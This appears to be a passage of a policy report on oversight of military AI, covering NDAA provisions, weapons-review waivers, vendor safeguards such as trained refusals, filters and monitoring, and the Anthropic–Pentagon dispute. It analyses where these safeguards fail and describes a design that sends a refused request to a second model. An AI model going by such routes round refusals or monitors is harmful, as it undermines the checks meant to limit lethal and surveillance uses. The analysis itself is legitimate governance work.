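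Bans suit uses that are easy to define. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that the 2026 defence act bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Anyone can check whether a computer is running DeepSeek. A ban on careless targeting would be worthless, because nobody could tell in advance what it forbade. Congress has to write a standard for problems of that kind.

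If Congress passes no law on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can largely do as it likes with them, but it still needs Congress to pass a funding bill before it has new money to spend. The $54 billion for the autonomous warfare group is only a request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), which would fund the fiscal year that began on 1 October, was still a draft on 15 November. Congress can also hold back part of a budget until it gets the information it wants. The 2026 act froze a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

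Legislatures have a harder time cutting off money for a single program. Targeting software may share a contract with logistics tools that everyone wants, and troops can keep using a copy they already have.

Legislatures can summon vendors as well as officials to hearings, a power that brigade commanders lack. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, senators of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about national security risks from his firm's actions. But some witnesses don't cooperate, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. The budget analyst Todd Harrison told The New York Times that Hegseth had hurt his own funding request by refusing to engage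 with lawmakers on the Iran war. If Harrison is right, officials have a reason to answer questions at hearings, because lawmakers also control their funding.

Auditors make up for some of what lawmakers lack because they have time, specialist staff and access to records, and the armed services don't decide their promotions. GAO auditors found the vacancies in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office, but they could not order anyone to fill them.

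### What Congress has enacted

Congress makes most of its rules on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. Three recent acts have each required the Pentagon to reveal more about Directive 3000.09, as Basumallik and colleagues show:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the Directive, with the reasons for it.
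- The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver.
- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex.

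These provisions give members of the defence committees information that the public lacks, but none of them limits what the Pentagon may build. If the Pentagon met the White House's September deadline for updating the Directive without announcing it, it had to brief the committees within a month. The committees should also be receiving the figures on approvals that the Pentagon won't give to reporters.

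The waiver rule has a gap because the Pentagon must report an original waiver but not its extensions. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review of a drone for six months and then kept extending the waiver for four years, the waiver might not reappear in later annual reports. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected term, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

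The 2026 act also covers AI that isn't part of a weapon, including general-purpose models that the Directive leaves out. It orders the Pentagon to form a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. But Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

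A new AI Futures Steering Committee must plan for more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Its joint chairs are the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the weapons review, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who takes part in that review. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and will dissolve at the end of that year. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before it reports.

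The Pentagon was supposed to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. By the end of June no public document showed whether it had done so, and the law doesn't require the Pentagon to tell anyone. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one member of Congress could stop such a committee from becoming a formality. That seems plausible, but one member's interest is a weak safeguard for a statute.

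### The texts for 2027

In June 2026, the House and Senate armed services committees drafted rules on the use of force itself. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the main draft. Senator Adam Schiff, another Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act.

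The House committee's bill includes an incident programme, which the trade publication MeriTalk describes as a way to identify, track and fix problems with AI across the department. The three texts compare as follows:

| | House committee | Senate committee (Coons–Reed) | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Updated policy must preserve human command responsibility and identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus a list of features that systems must have | A "designated commander" holds "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" |
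| Incident records | Programme covering AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Repository that the testing office, DOT&E, must run |
| Left to the Pentagon | Most of the content, to be settled within a year | How much judgment is appropriate | Much less, but with wide exemptions |

Coons and Reed kept the Directive's vague phrase but added features that an inspector can check. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. An inspector can test a drone's stop control in an afternoon. The requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" is weaker, because people can be responsible for a result they had no real chance to change.

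The Senate text would also write the Directive's senior review into law. It doesn't mention the waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant one. The HALO Act keeps the same three approvers at each stage and provides no waiver. It would also require review of some defensive weapons that the Directive exempts, if they would operate over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

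Schiff's bill comes closest to settling whose judgment prevails, but its choice of designated commander is odd. It defines that person as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command over the weapon, which for the Iran campaign would presumably have been the four-star head of Central Command. The bill lets the commander answer for a whole "class of engagements", so one officer wouldn't have to judge every target personally. Judging 500 a day would leave 58 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Congress would then know exactly whom to summon after a bad strike, but someone much more junior would still do the checking.

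The HALO Act covers cases such as a drone swarm whose target tanks scatter before it arrives. The designated commander would have to conduct a review before a weapon could attack unauthorised targets or materially expand its set of targets. An unmanned weapon that lost its radio link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. These rules would give up some of the military advantage of autonomy, because the tanks may escape while the swarm waits for the commander's review.

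The bill would largely exempt targeting software. It excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons and, separately, systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers more. It would classify AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence" and require written approval from an official at or above the rank of under secretary or vice chairman. Its exception for experiments applies only in a controlled environment, so the armed services couldn't avoid approval by calling combat use a trial.

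Gillibrand's proposal would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committees 15 days' notice before deployment and name the people accountable for the system. In an emergency, the Pentagon could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. Fifteen days is enough time to demand a briefing and ask awkward questions, but not to pass a law. The notice applies to the first use of a *category* of AI, so once the Pentagon had told Congress about target recommendation, it might not have to report the next product that did the same job.

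The House committee's text defers most to the Pentagon, but it raises a better question than the Senate's. It would require procedures to identify "the human commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Those are three different jobs, so an honest answer would show whether anyone holds each of them.

Incident records could be the most useful part of all three texts. Records of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are more common than disasters and fewer people have career reasons to hide them. But the records will be only as complete as the reports units send in. Schiff's bill assigns the incident repository to DOT&E, and the Senate text would have the same office check that systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

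### A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons

The Senate committee's text would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. A ban works well for this kind of use because the forbidden act is easy to identify, the president already holds the authority, and a mistake would be irreversible. The argument against it comes from the "always" half of the nuclear dilemma, since a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want retaliation to be automatic. The United States has dealt with that fear in ways that keep a person in charge, such as giving commanders authority in advance.

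A ban on AI making launch decisions doesn't cover the information behind those decisions. Suppose warning software reports with 97% confidence that 200 missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, the order complies with the ban because a human made the decision, even if the software mistook a group of satellites for an attack.

Schiff's bill also tries to cover earlier steps in the decision. It forbids using AI to remove a human from actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", wording close to that of the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. But the exemption for autonomous systems that aren't weapons applies here too, so read literally, the prohibition might not cover warning software. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that. Gillibrand also proposed banning the use of AI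 to choose nuclear targets, but the Senate committee left this out.

### Where the final bill stands

As of 7 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version in June by 44 votes to 12, according to its *FY27 NDAA Committee Markup Amendment Tracker*. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version when a vote of 50 to 46 fell short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to military action against Iran and to the overall level of funding. The full House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, adds that Republicans arranged to attach a measure on identity checks for voters.

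By 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, thought that the defence bill could pass if it was attached to another bill, and he took a first procedural step towards combining it with a stopgap funding measure. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Four days after Thune's move, senators were still preparing the package, and House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Negotiators had not published a text when Thune spoke, so outsiders could not tell which of the AI provisions had survived.

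This Congress ends in early January, when Democrats take control of the House. If the bill has not passed by then, the new Congress would have to start again. The notice rules from earlier years would stay in force.

### Law or policy

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls for firm limits in the 2027 act. One reason to prefer a law to a directive is that a law has public authority, since voters can look up how their representative voted on it. The three officials who review autonomous weapons are unelected, and their work is secret.

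The other main reason is that a statute lasts until another statute changes it, while the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 whenever it likes. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board also couldn't waive a review written into law, because it can waive only requirements that the law doesn't set. A statute's protection has limits, though. The testing office still existed in law after Hegseth's cuts, but for a time it had too few people to do its work well.

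Congress is slow, as the assessment of AI models in the 2026 act shows. The Pentagon has until 1 June 2027 to finish its method and until 1 January 2028, two years after Congress passed the law, to apply it to the major systems already in use. American forces reportedly used Claude through the Maven Smart System in February 2026, 22 months before the deadline for assessing such a system. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, one released in January 2026 could reach the armed forces in February, be used throughout a war and become obsolete before anyone had to assess it.

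Congress chose those dates, so it could choose earlier ones. The team must also brief the defence committees within 30 days of each milestone, which gives lawmakers a chance to press for faster work. The executive isn't reliably quick either. Three months after the deadline for updating the Directive, nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether it had met the deadline. Slowness is a good reason to keep technical numbers out of a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving out a requirement that somebody be able to stop the weapon, because that requirement won't be out of date by next year.

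Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. But if the law expires in a year when Congress is deadlocked, the rule disappears. The government's power to conduct warrantless surveillance expired in June 2026, and in December lawmakers were still discussing whether to renew it. A safer design would keep the old rule in force until Congress replaced it.

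Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, and it shows in the same provision. The 2026 act defines a major AI system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. User numbers are a strange measure of danger. The 18th Airborne Corps reportedly ran its targeting with about twenty people, so a similar tool could serve 24 such teams, or about 480 users, without counting as major, while an office program that schedules meetings for 600 people would count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and that the act doesn't make clear how the Pentagon must assess them.

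A lawmaker can see that mistake without understanding neural networks, just by asking what the threshold would leave out. Congress can also borrow expertise from GAO auditors, independent testers and former officers, and it can require a result without prescribing the engineering. It has more trouble with questions such as how long a reviewer needs to check a target. Schiff's bill permits tests of whether operators have enough time but doesn't require them.

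Secrecy limits Congress less than it limits the public, because members of the defence committees can read classified reports. But they can't easily discuss what they read, so voters can't judge whether the committees acted on it. The rule that waiver notices must be unclassified is a sensible response, although the notices still go to the committees rather than the public. A committee chair could inform the public by publishing a yearly count of waivers without naming the weapons.

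Partisan disputes over the Iran war, the size of the budget and voter identification have delayed the 2027 act. Disagreement about autonomous weapons has not been the cause, since Republicans on the Senate committee adopted the text that Democrats had written. That text also includes a proposal by Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, to assess whether soldiers who use AI lose essential skills. Because the rules on military AI are part of this bill, unrelated disputes can delay them, though Congress nearly always passes the bill in the end.

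A partisan Congress may also oversee a president of the other party more harshly than one of its own. When Democrats take the House in January, they will be able to hold hearings and request audits without Republican votes, but they won't be able to ban anything unless the Senate and the president agree.

### Reports and the people who write them

Most of what Congress has enacted depends on the Pentagon reporting on itself. This is weaker than inspection or a warning from an outsider because the department chooses the facts and the wording. The consequences of a late or uninformative report are also unclear. In Feaver's model, the chance of punishment matters as much as the chance of detection, and Congress seldom punishes a missed deadline, although freezing Hegseth's travel money was an exception.

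Generative AI could make these reports even less informative. The House bill would speed up the approval of new models for the Pentagon's own AI platforms, and officials with access to a language model may well use it to draft reports to Congress. That would save time, and a clear draft corrected by an expert could be better than one written by a tired officer. But if nobody checks the draft, a model working from old records would repeat their errors as fact, much as staff at Minab kept passing on the wrong label for a school.

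Using software to compile incident reports would also remove a possible source of warnings. An official who compiles a year of reports by hand may notice that one drone keeps attacking the wrong kind of lorry, and may tell someone. If software does this work, there may be no one to notice the pattern, and Congress would still receive its report on time but learn less from it than before.

Committees could respond by asking for the underlying records and for a named official to vouch for the contents. Auditors could then trace a sample of claims back to their sources. If one claim in ten is wrong, a check of ten random claims has a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and a check of twenty has an 88% chance. Such checks take less work than auditing a weapon. The HALO Act would go further by making the defence secretary attest in writing whether each system already in use complies with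 the law, and stop using any that does not. But the same clause provides for the secretary to submit any justification for continuing to use such a system, which would give the Pentagon an argument for ignoring the ban.

Schiff's bill would also let people who develop, test or use military AI report concerns confidentially, and it refers to existing whistleblower protections for contractors' employees. However, confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". An operator who wants to report an unlawful strike could take this to mean that the report wouldn't be confidential. The drafters may have meant only misconduct by the person making the report, but the wording isn't limited to that.

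## What vendors can control after delivery

A firm that supplies AI can keep more control after delivery than a missile maker can. It may run the model on its own computers, see some of the requests soldiers send, replace the model with a newer version, and train it to refuse certain tasks. A missile maker has little control because the buyer stores the missile, chooses the target and fires it without asking.

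How much control a vendor keeps depends mostly on who runs the computers its models are on. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, in which the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models only through the cloud and OpenAI runs its own safety software around them.

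During a wider dispute over limits on Anthropic's models, the Pentagon charged that the company could interfere with operations. Anthropic answered that it can't see or stop what the Pentagon does with a model. A firm in that position also can't check whether the Pentagon is keeping to the contract.

### Seven means of control

| Means | What it can prevent | Does it work on a classified or customer-run network? | Who would notice a failure |
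|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbidden uses that the customer would have to admit to | On paper, but the vendor can't check | An insider or a journalist |
| Trained refusals | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden | Yes | The operator who gets the answer |
| Filters | Requests and answers that match a forbidden pattern | Only if someone runs them there | Whoever reads the logs |
| Monitoring | Repeated misuse, once someone acts on the data | Usually not | The vendor's analysts |
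| Staff placed with the customer | Misuse that they see and report | Yes, with security clearances | The staff themselves |
| Updates | Repetition of a known fault | Only when the customer installs them | The customer's testers |
| Withdrawal of service | All further use of a hosted system | Not if the customer holds a working copy | Every user, at once |

A usage policy is the part of a contract that lists permitted and forbidden uses. Microsoft (2025) says its terms require customers to apply human oversight and prohibit using its services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that would rule out much of what an army does, so someone at Microsoft has to decide what it means for a defence ministry. Even a specific policy can give the vendor little power. According to press reports summarised in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), Google's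 classified agreement with the Pentagon contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. But Google can't veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work even on a classified network with no connection to the vendor and none of its employees present. But the model has no information beyond the request, and a request to list the buildings near a crossroads could come from someone planning a strike or an evacuation. An operator who receives an answer that the training should have blocked also has little reason to report it.

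Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. OpenAI calls its filters classifiers and expects them to help it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

 

The volume of prompts makes it hard to monitor for misuse. According to Fudan University, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, in five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. If a filter wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of 20 million prompts, it would produce 20,000 false alarms, or more than 130 a day, and on a secret network only people with clearances could read them. A more lenient filter would raise fewer alarms but miss more misuse.

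OpenAI lets the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the firm keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. If a filter in that stack blocked a lawful request, each side could argue that the agreement supported its position.

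OpenAI adds that it won't put its models on "edge devices", meaning equipment such as drones that would run the model on board. This keeps the models out of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud can still help write the drone's orders. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a Pentagon contest for technology to direct drone swarms. One successful entrant plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions.

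A vendor can monitor only what happens on its own computers. Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. Even in its own cloud, it promises not to read customers' content when it investigates how they use its services. It may therefore know how much storage a military unit uses but not what the unit stores.

Vendor staff who work with the customer can see uses of a system that a storage bill would not show. OpenAI's agreement provides for engineers with security clearances to work alongside the government's users. Such an engineer might notice that a team is using a summarising tool to pick targets. But the engineer may not be allowed to tell managers without clearances, and would be reporting on people they work with every day.

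The host of a model can update it for every user overnight, which can correct a fault or introduce a new one. Anthropic can't do either by itself on the Pentagon's networks, according to its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (AI News, 2026) quotes his court statement that the firm lacks the access to disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during operations. The Pentagon can test a new version before using it, which protects it from sabotage and careless updates, but a known fault stays in place until the Pentagon acts.

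Some faults appear only in the field. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that users may miss these faults because they can't see how a system reaches its answers. A vendor that can't see the network will learn about such a fault only if the customer reports it.

### Between the developer and the soldier

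The firm that trains a model often has no direct dealings with the soldiers who use it. Anthropic's Claude reached American defence users through a 2024 partnership with Palantir and ran on Amazon's cloud. Palantir is an integrator, a company that connects models to military data and builds the interfaces and procedures staff use to work with them.

Suppose an integrator's software sends a model five requests: a summary of a report, the coordinates in it, a comparison of two images, a ranking of several sites and a short paragraph explaining the ranking. The developer's filter may not flag any of them. The integrator designed the sequence and knows that it ends in a recommendation to strike. If a strike follows, only the armed forces may learn what it hit.

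Integrators deserve at least as much scrutiny as model developers. They can also be harder to replace, because a whole headquarters may organise its work around their software. The Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2025. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to monitor systems owned by private firms.

With so many companies involved, each can blame another after a bad strike. Fudan University's paper proposes keeping five kinds of record for high-risk uses:

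- the model's version and safety settings
- the sources of the data and when someone last updated them
- the system's outputs and stated confidence
- the human review, including recommendations that people rejected
- the commander's authorisation and the legal advice behind it

The paper would also specify what data and explanations contractors owe investigators. A developer could supply little beyond the first item, so the integrator and the armed forces would bear most of the duty.

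### Maven, Starlink and Unit 8200

Vendors have cut off or abandoned military customers. The first well-known case involved Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began by using AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed a contract for it in September 2017, and many employees objected. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that the firm would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

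Google's managers decided to withdraw from Maven, reportedly because of a backlash from employees, not because of evidence that the Pentagon had misused the software. They gave up work that the company had expected to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018), though executives had played it down as a $9 million contract. Google was working through another contractor, ECS Federal, and the Pentagon had no evident way to appeal the decision. But the Pentagon had nine months' notice, and others continued the work. US forces have since used Maven's tools to find targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. By 2026, Google was supplying the Pentagon with AI for classified networks.

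Ukraine lost Starlink coverage without notice in 2022. Starlink is a satellite internet service, not an AI system, but an army can depend on it in a similar way. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), found that Elon Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals around 30 September. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later retook the town.

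Musk apparently relied on his own estimate of the danger. The three people who described the order to Reuters believed he feared that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon, which could tell them little. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the report inaccurate without identifying an error, and Musk has said he would never do such a thing. The episode is separate from his refusal the same month to provide coverage for an attack near Crimea. Even if Musk judged the nuclear risk correctly, no elected government had asked him to judge it, and nobody could overrule him in time.

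Microsoft's decision in 2025 was slower and better documented. In May it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* identifies the unit as Unit 8200, the military's surveillance agency. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

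Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had worked from the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails (Smith, 2025). They never opened the unit's files. The records supported parts of the newspaper's story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Without those sources, the company might still have believed the result of its first review.

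The ministry could appeal only to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the company gave Israeli officials a chance to show that they had complied with its terms. It mentions no similar opportunity for the Palestinians whose calls the unit had reportedly recorded. Outsiders can't judge the result well either because, according to Access Now's *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, the company has not disclosed which services it suspended.

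The legal publication Lawfare concluded that private firms can now use "kill switches" against state surveillance, though a firm can switch off only its own service. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that the IDF unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands and moved it hastily, possibly to Amazon, after an article about the surveillance appeared. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft.

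### Decision sovereignty

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* sets out how a government might prevent suppliers from repeating these episodes with its own forces. The paper defines decision sovereignty as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when to change versions, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval.

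Vendors can weaken a government's control over its military AI without meaning any harm. They build their own rules into a model, change it through updates, and gain bargaining power because they could withdraw it. They may be the only people who can explain why it refused a request. Military staff also get used to one model and start to treat its limits as normal.

The proposed remedy is to treat every model as a replaceable part. State-controlled software would sit between the models and the staff. It would choose a model for each task, apply the state's own limits, keep the logs and require a person's approval before anyone acts. If one model refused to summarise a report on a chemical plant, the software could record the refusal, send the report to a second model and alert a reviewer. The supplier's refusal would serve as a warning, and the state would decide how to respond. The paper's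 test for buyers is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Fudan University's paper points out that using several firms also reduces each one's ability to enforce its own policy. If one company refuses a task that the other seven will do, its refusal has little effect on what the armed forces do.

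Continuity is a strong reason to make models replaceable. Troops shouldn't lose a system during a battle because a chief executive has changed his mind. But the paper presents a design without experiments, and changing models may be harder than it suggests. A new model makes different mistakes, so reviewers have to learn where it fails and testers have to repeat their tests. The Pentagon could not rely on a backup model that its depleted testing staff had not tested.

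Someone also has to build the software in the middle, probably an integrator. The state could end up able to replace any of its eight models but not the platform they run through. To avoid that, it would need rights to the code and logs, and permission to hire another firm to maintain them.

If a state replaces a supplier's limits with its own, it still has to decide who within the state sets them. Before removing the limits a supplier has built into a model, which the think tank CEPA describes as a "brake", a government should put its own in place. A brigade staff in a hurry shouldn't be able to switch those off.

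Contracts can deal with part of the problem more cheaply. After Musk threatened in 2025 to retire a spacecraft that NASA relies on (he later retracted the threat), former NASA deputy head Lori Garver called for "contractual assurances" that he would not cut off services to the government. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting operations if the Pentagon dropped the company. A ministry could require such help by contract, along with a notice period and a duty to keep the service running during an operation already under way.

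### Vendors and the five tests

Vendors know the model well but know little about the operation. A developer can therefore judge whether a model is reliable enough for a kind of task, but is poorly placed to judge whether a particular strike is justified. Integrators know more about the task, though they too may never learn what happened on the ground.

How quickly a vendor can act depends on whether it made the decision beforehand. A filter can block a request in a fraction of a second, but Microsoft took 50 days to disable the services after *The Guardian* reported the problem. A vendor can therefore prevent an attack only through limits it set before anyone planned the attack, and those limits can't take account of the circumstances.

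A vendor's power to stop a system ranges from complete to nonexistent. A firm that hosts a service can end it for everyone, as Musk reportedly did around Kherson, but may be unable to stop one harmful use without interrupting many legitimate ones. A firm whose model runs on the customer's network may have no power after delivery. Between these extremes, a firm can withdraw from a project, but a competitor may take its place.

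Vendors are independent of the chain of command, since no general decides their engineers' promotions, but much less independent of the customer's money. A firm investigating a bad strike might also find its own model at fault. Toh and Ayoub report that industry leaders are gaining influence over policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake.

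Answerability is the vendors' weakest point. Their executives answer to owners, and to courts if they break a contract, but voters can't remove them. Employees and journalists put effective pressure on Google and Microsoft, but only after learning about the projects, which secrecy will often prevent. Such pressure also pushes firms towards whatever their staff and customers care about most, which may not be what the wider public would choose.

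Vendors are better suited to giving warnings than to approving operations. A contract could require a developer to list the tasks for which its model is too unreliable, and require the ministry to respond in writing before using the model for any of them. It could also protect the engineers who see problems first. Microsoft now lets employees anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used, but an engineer on a classified project may be unable to describe the problem to anyone at the company. That engineer needs to be able to tell someone with a clearance outside both the company and the military unit, such as an inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee.

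## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over who sets the limits

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work because the company would not lift its bans on using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for anything lawful.

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. Facts below without another citation come from that order, and the two sides did not dispute most of them.

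### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

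In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but those two. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by ordering that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

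The phrase "any lawful use" removes the vendor's own limits and leaves only the government's. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so under this wording the Pentagon could build Claude into one as long as officials followed Directive 3000.09.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei wanted to limit Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because he considered it not reliable enough for work where a mistake could be grave. His reason for the limit on surveillance was that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

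Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the second treats it as indispensable to them.

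Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The ban and its justification

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The air campaign against Iran began the next day, and American forces reportedly used Claude in it.

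The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Michael was a poor choice to assess the risk because he had spent three months negotiating with the company, and the Pentagon's regulations assigned the job to the under secretary for intelligence. The law also required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent did not discuss any.

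### Two courts and two statutes

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon had relied on both a 2010 law that lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March and got opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law |
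| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, the government gave up its main argument, Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a battle. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

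That left distrust, which Lin traced to Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied the company a chance to respond, and had stretched a sabotage law to cover an open disagreement over a contract. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

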